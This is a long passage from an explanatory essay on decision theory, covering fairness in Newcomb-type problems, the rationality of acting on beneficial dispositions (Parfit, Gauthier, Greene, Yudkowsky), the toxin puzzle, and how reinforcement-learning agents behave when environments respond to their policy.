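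Another blackmail case from the same 2015 paper is much less open to complaint. A rumour says that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether it does. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if the house is clear and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. EDT recommends paying, because people who get the letter and pay turn out to have no termites. If a tenth of houses have termites, people who would pay on getting the letter lose $100,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100,000. EDT fails this test, and even someone who insists on equal opportunities can accept it as fair, because everyone runs the same risk of termites and paying does nothing to reduce it.

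### Defining the class

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky tries to state more exactly which problems are fair by asking which facts about an agent one would need to calculate her outcome. A problem is *action-determined* if one would need only the acts she has already performed. It is *decision-determined* if one would need only her decision-type, meaning the sort of choice she makes in a given decision, whether or not she has made it yet. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, since the predictor uses her decision-type before she acts.

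Yudkowsky looks at how the outcome arises because the record of who received what can mislead. Suppose that everyone who has chosen vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has chosen B was ill for a month. People with one of two genotypes would be ill for only a day if they chose B, but by coincidence none of them ever has. The outcome therefore seems to depend only on the choice, when it also depends on genes. This means the problem isn't decision-determined, and people with that genotype would be foolish to copy the majority if they knew all this.

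Yudkowsky then imagines Gloria, who knows how outcomes depend on decision-types and always makes the choice whose type has the highest expected payoff. On decision-determined problems, no agent does better than Gloria. Causalists do equally well on action-determined problems, and he thinks CDT is exactly suited to that class.

This invites the charge that each theory wins in a class chosen to suit it. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that if the best decision is the one with the highest expected utility, and expected utility is calculated differently under each theory, then every theory is best by its own standard. An evidentialist could also choose a favourable class, by grouping people with the same information according to what they chose.

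Yudkowsky has a partial answer. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so Gloria does as well as the causalist on action-determined problems and better on the rest. That is an advantage over a theory that does better on some problems by doing worse on others. But Gloria wins by construction, because when payoffs depend on decision-types and an agent picks the decision-type with the best payoff, no agent can do better. Yudkowsky is careful not to claim that this makes her rational.

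A causalist may also object to the larger class, arguing that the purpose of choosing is to produce good effects, and that rewarding people for how they will choose is as arbitrary as rewarding them for believing the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. Rescuing him costs a selfish driver $20 in food and petrol, so the driver will do it only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay him $100 afterwards. The driver doesn't care how the hitchhiker thinks. Self-interested people often treat others according to what they expect them to do, so it isn't arbitrary that a predicted choice affects how someone is treated.

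The example is persuasive, but it doesn't fit the definition, because a real driver would judge the hitchhiker by his face and voice, and some honest people blush more than others. Yudkowsky concedes that the case is only "decision-contaminated" and that Gloria would have nothing to say about it. His definition also requires that a problem depend only on decisions the agent definitely faces at some point. Read strictly, that excludes the transparent boxes and the mechanical blackmail, where people can gain or lose because of how they would have responded to something they never saw. FDT's defenders need a wider class of fair problems if they want to count those cases as victories.

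*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes a definition of fairness with different conditions. The predictor simulates the agent perfectly but can't reward her for her theory, and she knows in advance what kinds of simulation she might be in. A commenter replies that these conditions may remove the disagreement they are supposed to test, because CDT may also recommend one box to an agent who might be the simulation. As the case of three simulations showed, CDT's recommendation depends on the number of simulations, so the conditions don't always remove the disagreement. But a definition of fairness shouldn't make the answer depend on a detail like that.

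Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT never loses in a fair problem, but they acknowledge that they have no formal criterion for fairness and say they would like one so that people could test the claim systematically. Without one, the claim is hard to refute, because a defender can answer almost any counterexample by saying that the problem wasn't fair.

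## If a disposition pays, is the act it produces rational?

A causalist can drop the complaint that Newcomb's problem is unfair, and even wish she were a one-boxer, and still take both boxes. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce imagines a conversation between Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and finds a million in her bank account. When Irene asks whether she would like to be the refusing type, Rachel says yes, because the psychologist who predicts their choices would then have paid her the million. But she still thinks people of either type should take the $1,000.

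Irene believes that Rachel has just conceded the argument. To get from Rachel's wish to one-boxing, she needs something like this:

1. Before the prediction, people disposed to take one box can expect to end up much richer than people disposed to take both.
2. So it is rational, before the prediction, to acquire that disposition.
3. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
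4. So it is rational to take one box.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. The third, which one might call the transfer principle, is where Rachel stops.

### Left in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tells the original hitchhiker story about himself. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

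Yudkowsky and Soares add payoffs. The agent will lose the equivalent of $1,000,000 if she is still in the desert when her water runs out. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, can't enforce the deal, and detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest people, their losses are:

| | Driver takes her to the city | Driver leaves her | Average loss |
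|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay in the city | loses $1,000 (99%) | loses $1,000,000 (1%) | $10,990 |
| Would refuse in the city | loses nothing (1%) | loses $1,000,000 (99%) | $990,000 |

A CDT agent can foresee in the desert that she will refuse to pay once she reaches the city, because she will already be safe and paying will cost her $1,000 and achieve nothing. Her promise to pay is therefore a lie. An EDT agent does no better, because in the city she will already know that she is safe.

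Parfit argues that she can't simply decide to pay, even though that decision would save her life, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. If she could sincerely decide to pay, she would already have a different disposition.

Most people feel that she should pay, but this supports one-boxing less strongly than it seems to, because refusing to pay also means cheating someone who saved her life. To isolate the question about rationality, Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) stipulates that the traveller cares only about getting home as cheaply as possible, but this is hard to keep in mind. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes when both are transparent and full. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent, and suspect that the moral overtones of the desert case, or the vividness of dying there, explain these different choices.

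Greene also gives an example in which one person is both the driver and the hitchhiker, and cheats nobody. Someone who can't face her usual four laps of the park makes a deal with herself to run only three. The deal gets her out of the house only if she expects to keep it. If she can tell that after three laps she will judge it best to run the fourth, she stays at home and gets no exercise.

### Gauthier moves the test

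David Gauthier defended the transfer principle while trying to show that rational people keep their agreements. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) sets out Gauthier's reasoning. On the standard self-interest theory, an act is rational if it has the best expected result for the agent. Gauthier applies that test only to dispositions, and counts an act as rational if it results from a disposition that passes.

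He argues that people who break promises whenever they would benefit can't fully hide this from others, who then exclude them from profitable agreements, so trustworthy people do better overall. He concludes that being trustworthy is rational, and that keeping a promise is therefore rational too, even when breaking it would bring a greater benefit.

Gauthier first defended his theory by arguing that the standard theory implies people should switch to his, since those who accept his theory do better. Shelly Kagan raised a dilemma for this argument. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter.

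Gauthier later argued directly that accepting his theory is in our interests. Parfit replies that this gives us a practical reason to believe the theory, but that only evidence could show it is true. The same reply applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from their children. They are right, but a belief can be useful to a daughter without being correct.

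### Bombs, coconuts and burnt manuscripts

Parfit's main objection is that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A mild example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But the only reliable way for her to stop overworking would be to care much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. If happiness is what matters, Kate has good reason to keep a desire that regularly makes her do what is worse for her.

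A more violent example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him is pointless. While drugged, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now achieve nothing, but they still come from a disposition that benefits the man, so Gauthier must call them rational.

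A one-boxer can avoid this conclusion by adopting a narrower principle: a disposition justifies an act only if the benefit came from someone predicting that act. The robber gives up because he expects the safe to stay shut, and he doesn't care about the manuscripts, so burning them remains irrational. The principle can still justify one-boxing, because Newcomb's predictor rewards people it predicts will one-box.

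The narrower principle doesn't help with Parfit's other case. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and makes the other his slave by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself into someone who ignores threats whatever the cost, and the threats stop. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both over a coconut. Here the predicted act, ignoring a threat, is what protected the slave, and it is now about to kill him. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, but he later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the transfer principle:

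- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.
- (C) It is rational if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

Under (A), the slave should let the bomb go off. Gauthier meant (B) to prevent this, since the slave now sees that his disposition has turned out badly. But if the disposition had already saved his life once, acquiring it was a good thing overall, and (B) again implies that he should die rather than hand over a coconut, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach. Only (C) allows him to hand it over.

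But (C) does not support one-boxing. Suppose a woman trained herself last year to take one box, and the predictor examined her yesterday. Under (A), she should take one box. Under (B), she should too, as long as she thinks the training probably filled the box. Under (C), she should take both, because her disposition can no longer affect the prediction and acting on it would cost her $1,000. Parfit makes the same point about promises, arguing that being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement but often no longer does when the time comes to keep it.

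*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) proposes something closer to (B). According to Greene, it holds that following a plan is rational only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to it. The hitchhiker should therefore pay, since losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. Someone whose threat has failed shouldn't carry it out if that leaves her worse off than never having threatened. This criterion is attractive, but it still lets past benefits justify a present loss, and Parfit's slave, whose disposition once saved his life, seems to be a counterexample here too.

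### Paid for an intention

In discussing nuclear deterrence, Gauthier also argued that people who thought retaliation irrational would be unable to form the intention to retaliate, even if having that intention would protect them from attack. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this kind of claim. A billionaire offers someone a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She need not drink it to keep the money, which will already be in her account by the afternoon.

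The puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, but the billionaire pays for a state of mind at midnight, whereas a predictor would pay for an act he expects tomorrow. If neither of them makes mistakes, they pay different people:

| | Drinks the toxin | Doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink it | Both pay | Only the billionaire pays |
| Doesn't intend at midnight to drink it | Only a predictor pays | Neither pays |

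The difference also affects what binding oneself in advance can achieve. As Edward McClennen pointed out, someone who arranges before midnight for a machine to force the toxin down her throat ensures that she will drink it, but not that she *intends* to. A predictor who rewards predicted drinking would pay her, but Kavka's billionaire, who pays for the intention, might not.

Greene concludes that the toxin puzzle poses no special problem for people who always choose the best available act. Before midnight they should choose to have the intention, if they can, and after midnight they should drop it. He thinks they are as likely as anyone else to get the money. That seems doubtful, because someone who knows at eleven o'clock that she will drop the intention after midnight will struggle to form it, for the same reason that Parfit's hitchhiker can't just decide to pay. Someone who would drink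 the toxin has no such difficulty. Greene is right only if people can acquire an intention without expecting to act on it, perhaps by hypnosis.

He is more convincing about what the hitchhiker's driver wants. Parfit describes a traveller whose beliefs show in his face, and Gauthier describes people who can detect each other's dispositions. But a driver who sees a sincere belief or disposition won't help if he expects it to change before they reach the city. The driver cares about beliefs, dispositions and intentions only as evidence of what the traveller will do, so the hitchhiker faces a Newcomb problem rather than a toxin puzzle.

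### Binding oneself in time

Suppose a causalist who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week can buy a device that will force her to take one box, and that the predictor will take the device into account. At a reliability of 0.99, binding herself before the prediction raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the device. The day after the prediction, she would refuse it even as a gift, because it could no longer affect what is in the opaque box and would only make her leave $1,000 behind. In the smoking lesion problem, she would refuse a device that forced her not to smoke at any time, because it would deprive her of pleasure worth $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer.

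In the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that takes both boxes and can rewrite its own code will modify itself to take one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. But a causal decision theorist has reason to make this change only for predictions that her rewriting could influence. Suppose one predictor examines her on Sunday, she rewrites herself on Monday, and another predictor examines her on Tuesday. On Friday, both put boxes in front of her. Her new rule will be to take one box from Tuesday's predictor and both from Sunday's. Sunday's predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If Tuesday's predictor used only a brain scan from Sunday, she should take both of his boxes as well.

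Yudkowsky and Soares object that the correct decision theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that people abandon it for future problems and keep it for ongoing ones. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept this result. The result isn't contradictory, since Monday's decision has different effects on the two forecasts. But under the new rule, she treats two otherwise identical offers differently because of when she happened to think of rewriting herself.

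Greene shows how much can depend on that date. Suppose that a first psychologist deposits $1,000,000,000 if she predicts that the agent will accept $1,000. Later, a second psychologist deposits $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent will refuse it. Each is right 90 percent of the time. People who accept average $900,101,000, and people who refuse average $100,900,000. But a causalist who first learns of the setup between the two predictions would bind herself to refuse, because doing so raises her expected winnings by $799,000. If the first psychologist foresaw this, the causalist has probably already lost the $1,000,000,000.

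Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational people who do badly in cases like these do so because they can't bind themselves, not because they are irrational. Greene answers that causalists would also do well if they could charm the predictor into paying regardless of his forecast. Yet the predictor withholds the money because of what he expects them to choose, not because they lack charm. That remains his reason even if an ability they lack would have got them the money.

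### Judging theories by their success

Greene would prefer a theory whose followers don't need devices. People already fail to get what they want because they are ignorant, weak or unlucky, and he finds it odd to count their rationality as a further handicap. He calls a theory "success-first" if it aims to make its followers succeed, setting aside the effects of false beliefs and limited abilities. On this approach, one first works out which theory gets the best results and then looks for its principles.

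He takes this approach from Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either, and people who choose at random match half the time. But a large majority say "heads" and so do much better. Schelling concluded that a rule that works this well is a rational rule, whatever its rationale. The example makes a good case for learning from results, but it doesn't show that a successful rule can make a worse act rational, because saying "heads" is also the best act for each player, given what the other will probably say.

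Finding a success-first theory has proved difficult. McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans that she adopted because they were best at the time. She one-boxes if she resolved to do so before the prediction, but in the standard story she hears of the prediction only after it is made, so she has made no resolution and takes both boxes. Christopher Meacham's theory replaces actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. It says an agent should follow the overall strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. But if she weighs causal effects, her choice depends on how likely it is, given those beliefs, that the prediction has yet to be made. Nobody knows how to assign that probability, and with a near-perfect predictor she takes both boxes if it is below about one in a thousand.

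In 2013 Greene proposed that agents follow whatever plan had the greatest expected utility "at the beginning". He suggested this should mean the beginning of everything, so that the theory also covers predictions made before the agent was born. By 2018, however, he argued that an agent's decision theory can't have caused a prediction made before she existed, so comparing winnings in such cases tests whatever produced her rather than her theory. He found none of the earlier theories fully satisfactory and suspected that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

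The 2018 boundary makes the approach more plausible, because it measures only what a theory can cause. But a causalist can still ask why the most successful theory should determine which *act* is rational. That step applies the transfer principle to theories. On the island, a theory that recommends ignoring threats may well have the best results on average, but its followers will include the man who ignores a threat and dies over a coconut.

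### "Just do the act you envy"

In his blog post, Yudkowsky puts the case for success more bluntly: "Rational agents should WIN." He thinks we should look at who leaves with the most money and work out from that what is reasonable. To Joyce's Rachel, who wishes she were Irene's type, he replies that people may envy someone's genes but should never envy someone's mere choices. Irene got the million for a predicted choice that Rachel could also have made, so he thinks Rachel should "just do the act" she envies.

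The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She would like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her and then surprise him by taking both boxes. Chappell adapts Parfit's island story, in which Joe ignores threats and his neighbour Tom has a bomb. Joe was right to want the disposition, but Chappell thinks Joe's final act was disastrously foolish.

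Chappell also mentions a demon who tortures anyone whose reasoning is good enough. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had already set such cases aside. That objection is fair for the demon, but it doesn't answer the story about Joe, because Tom left Joe alone based on what he expected Joe to *do*.

Chappell is right about what Rachel wants, since copying Irene's act with an empty account would have got her nothing. Yudkowsky can reply that this comparison is unreal, because if Rachel had been going to refuse the $1,000, her account would have been full. Yudkowsky is then considering a choice together with the prediction of it, while Chappell is considering a choice made after the prediction. The slogan about envy doesn't show which of these Rachel should evaluate when she decides.

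### What a causalist can concede

A defender of CDT can therefore agree that a one-boxing disposition is valuable, pay to acquire it, and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act. She judges each choice by its effects. Acquiring the disposition before the prediction would gain her a million dollars, and taking the second box afterwards would gain her another $1,000. Gauthier, Greene and Yudkowsky each need some version of the transfer principle to use the disposition's value as an objection to taking both boxes. Evidentialists don't need it in the standard problem, where EDT already recommends taking one box, but they would need it to justify paying the driver.

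On this view, a causalist who successfully trains herself to take one box will one day pass up $1,000 and have to call her own act irrational. She may also have to stop believing CDT, if she can't otherwise make herself do what it counts as irrational. Parfit accepts both consequences for the self-interest theory. He argues that a theory can make people's lives go worse when they follow it in every act without failing on its own terms, provided it also implies that they should change. He compares such a theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and can't be blamed if the patient stays and dies.

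That defence works for a causalist who expected the predictor and did nothing. It doesn't cover someone who had no reason to expect him and first hears about the boxes when they are already in front of her. Under CDT, she never had a reason to change her disposition, because by the time she knew there was anything to gain, changing could no longer help. To defend her, a causalist has to use the opportunity defence and say that she took all the money available.

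## What do agents learn when their environment responds to their policy?

The people in these stories change their dispositions on purpose, by taking a drug or buying a device. A computer program can acquire a disposition through training, and neither the program nor its designer needs an opinion about Newcomb's problem. Whether the program takes one box or two depends on how it is trained.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, is in some state, picks an act and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each act in each state. The agent starts with a more or less arbitrary policy, tries different acts, and makes those that brought more reward more likely. The usual theory treats the environment as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current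 state and act. Two agents that pick the same act in the same state therefore face the same probabilities, even if one always picks that act there and the other rarely does.

### Careful cars

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. It gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days have fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so the experiment favours careful driving.

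Suppose a manufacturer puts many cars on the road, all of which always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment couldn't have detected this effect, because the car had the same reputation on both kinds of day. Real drivers have reportedly bullied cautious self-driving cars.

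Bell and colleagues model such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*. Like a Markov decision process, each has states, acts, a rule for rewards, a rule for moving between states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. But both rules depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its state and act. The other drivers respond to how often the car gives way in general, as well as to what it is doing now. They needn't respond rationally, so Bell and colleagues don't treat the situation as a game between rational players.

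Most of their results assume that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the environment's response. They think this is realistic because someone who can't read the exact probabilities off a program's code can still estimate them by running it many times.

An environment can also respond to what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the agent to find out whether it would have acted the same way if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets +1 if so and −1 if not. An agent that works this out will start ignoring its rewards because it is rewarded for doing so, which makes it hard to say whether the agent is really ignoring them.

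### A learner that compares acts

Newcomb's problem has only one state. Suppose that the agent takes one box with probability p, and that the predictor knows p but can't foresee how the agent's random draw will come out on a given day. He fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000p on average, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The average reward for the policy as a whole is

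p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Average pay for one-boxing | Average pay for two-boxing | Average reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

The best policy is to take one box every time, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row, as it does in Gibbard and Harper's calculation of U. An agent that accurately estimates what each act currently pays, and shifts towards the higher-paying one, will take both boxes more and more often. Each shift makes the predictor less likely to fill the box, and the agent ends up at p = 0, earning $1,000 a round.

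Policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, make the same mistake in a different way. They estimate the slope of the average reward, meaning how fast it rises as p rises, and then move p in the direction that seems to be uphill. To get the estimate, the program multiplies each reward by a score, which is 1/p if the agent took one box and −1/(1 − p) if it took both. Averaged over the agent's random choices, this comes to

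p × (1/p) × 1,000,000p − (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p)) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = −1,000

The true slope of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) is 999,000. The estimate therefore has the wrong sign, and the agent moves steadily downhill.

Raising p has two effects on the average reward. The agent leaves the $1,000 behind more often, which contributes −1,000 to the slope, and the predictor fills the box more often, which contributes 1,000,000. The standard estimate includes only the first effect. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the derivation drops every term for changes in the environment, because it assumes the environment doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise treats everything except the policy as constant. This assumption is correct in a Markov decision process, and it makes the method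 practical because the agent can learn without knowing how its environment works.

With Newcomb's prizes, the drift towards two-boxing would be slow. At p = 0.5, the estimate from a single round is usually either close to zero or about plus or minus two million. It takes around two million rounds to distinguish an average of −1,000 from that much noise, and an agent trained for less time might end up with any policy. The drift would show up much sooner in the version Bell and colleagues use, where the sure prize is 5 and the uncertain one is 10.

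### Comparing whole policies

The same agent would learn to take one box if it compared policies instead of acts. It could play many rounds at p = 0.49 and then many at p = 0.51, giving the predictor time to adjust to each. Its average payoffs would be $490,510 and $510,490. Dividing the difference of $19,980 by 0.02 gives the true slope, 999,000. Because the predictor responds to each policy while the agent is trying it, the comparison includes his response even if the agent doesn't know he exists.

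Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies of learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly gave the agent this kind of choice. Those agents learn the available policy with the highest expected reward conditional on choosing it, which is the quantity EDT maximises. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for its own class of learners, which generally choose as EDT recommends when the environment predicts them. It adds that decision theorists have not formally explained where EDT's conditional probabilities should come from in such problems. A learner that tries out whole policies can estimate them by counting what happened each time it used each policy.

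Natural selection also acts on whole policies. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. They faced Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time. After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1 percent of the agents and deleted 1 percent. Agents that had earned more were likelier to be copied and less likely to be deleted. The program also reassigned 0.1 percent of the agents to a random theory.

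An FDT agent leaves the 1,000 when it sees that both boxes are full and takes it when the large box is empty. It averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round, while a CDT agent averages 1,100. FDT agents took over quickly, within 200 generations even when everyone initially followed CDT. Topper then ran the model six times with random prizes and random accuracies above 50 percent, and FDT quickly took over in three of those runs. By his equations, FDT agents never earn less than CDT agents in this game, and they earn the same when FDT also recommends taking both boxes because the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too similar.

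Topper hoped to settle the dispute about the transparent boxes "empirically", rather than by philosophical argument, with a simulation that breeds agents according to their winnings. Such a simulation will breed more agents who leave the $1,000, but causalists never denied that people disposed to leave it get richer. The agents also didn't learn anything, since the program worked out each agent's choice from that agent's theory. The model still illustrates well how selection can favour an act that loses money every time anyone performs it.

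### Predicting the act itself

The learner that compares acts also takes one box if the predictor can foresee how the agent's random draw will come out and is right 99 percent of the time whichever act the agent picks. The average payoffs are then the usual $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, whatever p is. The average reward is 990,000p + 11,000(1 − p), so its slope is 979,000. The standard policy-gradient estimate is also 979,000, because at each p it is the difference between the two acts' average payoffs.

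Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can describe this version, since the reward depends only on the act. The predictor still moves first, and the act doesn't cause the money to be there. But the learner observes only which rewards go with which acts, so it can't tell whether an act produced a reward or a predictor put the reward in place because he foresaw the act.

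So the same algorithm behaves like EDT against a predictor that foresees the agent's draw, and like CDT against one that knows only p. When the predictor knows only p, the draw on a particular day gives the agent no further evidence about the box, because the predictor couldn't see the draw. This resembles the tickle defence in Solomon's case. When the predictor foresees the draw, the act is evidence about the box, and the learner responds to that evidence.

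*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment with a robot version of Newcomb's problem. The agent used SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each act, and it learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The paper suggests adding techniques from causal decision theory for cases where that isn't the desired choice. The calculations above show that an unmodified algorithm can make the causalist's choice if the predictor responds to the policy and can't foresee the draw.

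Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows p is more realistic for a computer program than one who knows the act, because a program can choose at least pseudo-randomly, while other people may know the probabilities from its source code. This is plausible for other drivers, who know a car's habits but not its next random number. It is less plausible for someone who can rerun the program with the same random seed. The distinction makes no difference for an agent that never randomises, because anyone who knows its policy also knows its act.

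### Where can learning settle?

Bell and colleagues studied agents that learn to estimate the value of each act in each state. One common type takes the act with the highest estimate but experiments in a small and shrinking share of rounds. Another, called softmax, gives every act some probability and gradually concentrates on the acts with the highest estimates.

They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every act the agent takes under it is among the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. This is a version of the condition that neither city meets in Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, since under any other policy the agent sometimes takes one box when two would have paid more.

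Bell and colleagues prove that if a learning agent's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. They assume that the agent experiments infinitely often, that its estimates of each act's value become accurate if its policy converges, and that in the long run it nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate. If the policy converged to one that wasn't strongly ratifiable, the estimates would eventually be higher for some other act, and the agent would switch to it. They also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's response to the policy is continuous.

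A problem can have several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. Suppose an agent must choose A or B, and another player chooses with the same probabilities. The agent gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, because an agent that tries A while the other player is choosing B gets nothing. Choosing A a third of the time is also ratifiable, but yields only 2/3 on average. Which policy the agent ends up with may depend on what it tried first.

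The convergence result requires the agent to keep experimenting. If it stops, the theorem guarantees only that its policy will be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the acts it actually takes pay equally well. Any policy that always picks the same act, such as always one-boxing, meets this condition. An agent that gives up two-boxing early may therefore collect a million dollars a round forever because it never discovers that two-boxing would have paid slightly more. This is luck, and an agent that gives up one-boxing early can get stuck with $1,000 a round in the same way.

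Some agents never settle on a policy. An agent that takes the act it values most, except for occasional experiments, can't converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy there is a 50–50 mixture. A softmax agent can mix its acts, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem, the Repellor Problem, and proved that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges in it. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the three acts equally, and learning pushes the agent away from that mixture whenever it gets close.

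A more natural example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Playing rock every time would be ideal, because the opponent would do the same and every game would be a draw. But an agent that always plays rock learns that paper would win, so it switches, and the opponent switches too. In experiments, both kinds of agent kept changing their policies, and one kind went through longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that neither kind ever settles on a policy.

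An agent can do well without ever settling on a policy. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes whichever act has the higher average payoff over its entire history, and experiments so rarely that the box is nearly always full while its policy is to one-box. Its first experiment with two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it switches. The predictor sees the new policy and leaves the box empty, and the average for two-boxing falls to $501,000. The agent goes back to one-boxing and needs nearly a thousand more experiments with a full box before two-boxing looks better again. It never converges, but it earns close to a million dollars a round because its average for two-boxing includes the $1,000 it got when two-boxing was its policy.

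Bell and colleagues' theorems about how often agents take each act allow for this. They show that an agent can end up taking an act in a vanishing share of rounds, even if the act always looks good in experiments, when taking it regularly yields low rewards. The drift to p = 0 therefore requires an agent whose estimates track its changing policy. An agent with a long memory may do much better in this problem, though it would be slower to notice if the predictor were no longer there.

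### Stable policies and optimal ones

Bell and colleagues left the analysis of policy-gradient methods to others. Much of the later work is called *performative reinforcement learning*, where "performative" means that a policy changes its environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two aims. A *performatively stable* policy is the best policy for the environment it produces, with that environment held fixed. A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it.

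In a problem with only one state, the stable policies are exactly the strongly ratifiable ones. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is optimal but not stable, because a one-boxer could gain by taking both boxes with the predictor's behaviour held fixed. That gain is only $1,000, whereas two-boxing, which is stable, earns $999,000 less than the optimum.

Until recently, most algorithms in this field looked for stable policies by repeated retraining. The designer deploys a policy, collects data, finds the policy that would do best in the environment those data describe, and deploys it. In Newcomb's problem, this method would turn a one-boxer into a two-boxer at the first retraining, because the data would show the opaque box full every time.

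In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) look for the optimum instead. Their algorithm estimates the slope by comparing the rewards of nearby policies, as in the example with 0.49 and 0.51. They prove that it reaches the optimum if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for acting randomly outweighs that response. In Newcomb's problem the response is worth a million dollars, so the bonus would have to be so large that the best policy under it would take one box only slightly more than half the time. The method could work without meeting this condition, but the proof doesn't show that it will reliably one-box.

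In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) correct the standard estimate of the slope directly. They show that the true slope is that estimate plus two terms, one for how the rewards change with the policy and one for how the probabilities of moving between states change with it. The worked example has only one state, so only the reward term matters. The reward term equals 1,000,000, and adding it to the standard estimate of −1,000 gives the correct slope of 999,000.

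In their experiments, the corrected method earned considerably more than algorithms that look for stable policies. But it needs a model of how the environment responds to the policy, whereas the standard method needs no model. The theoretical guarantee is also loose. It puts the final policy within roughly 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where γ is the discount factor, but if no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total.

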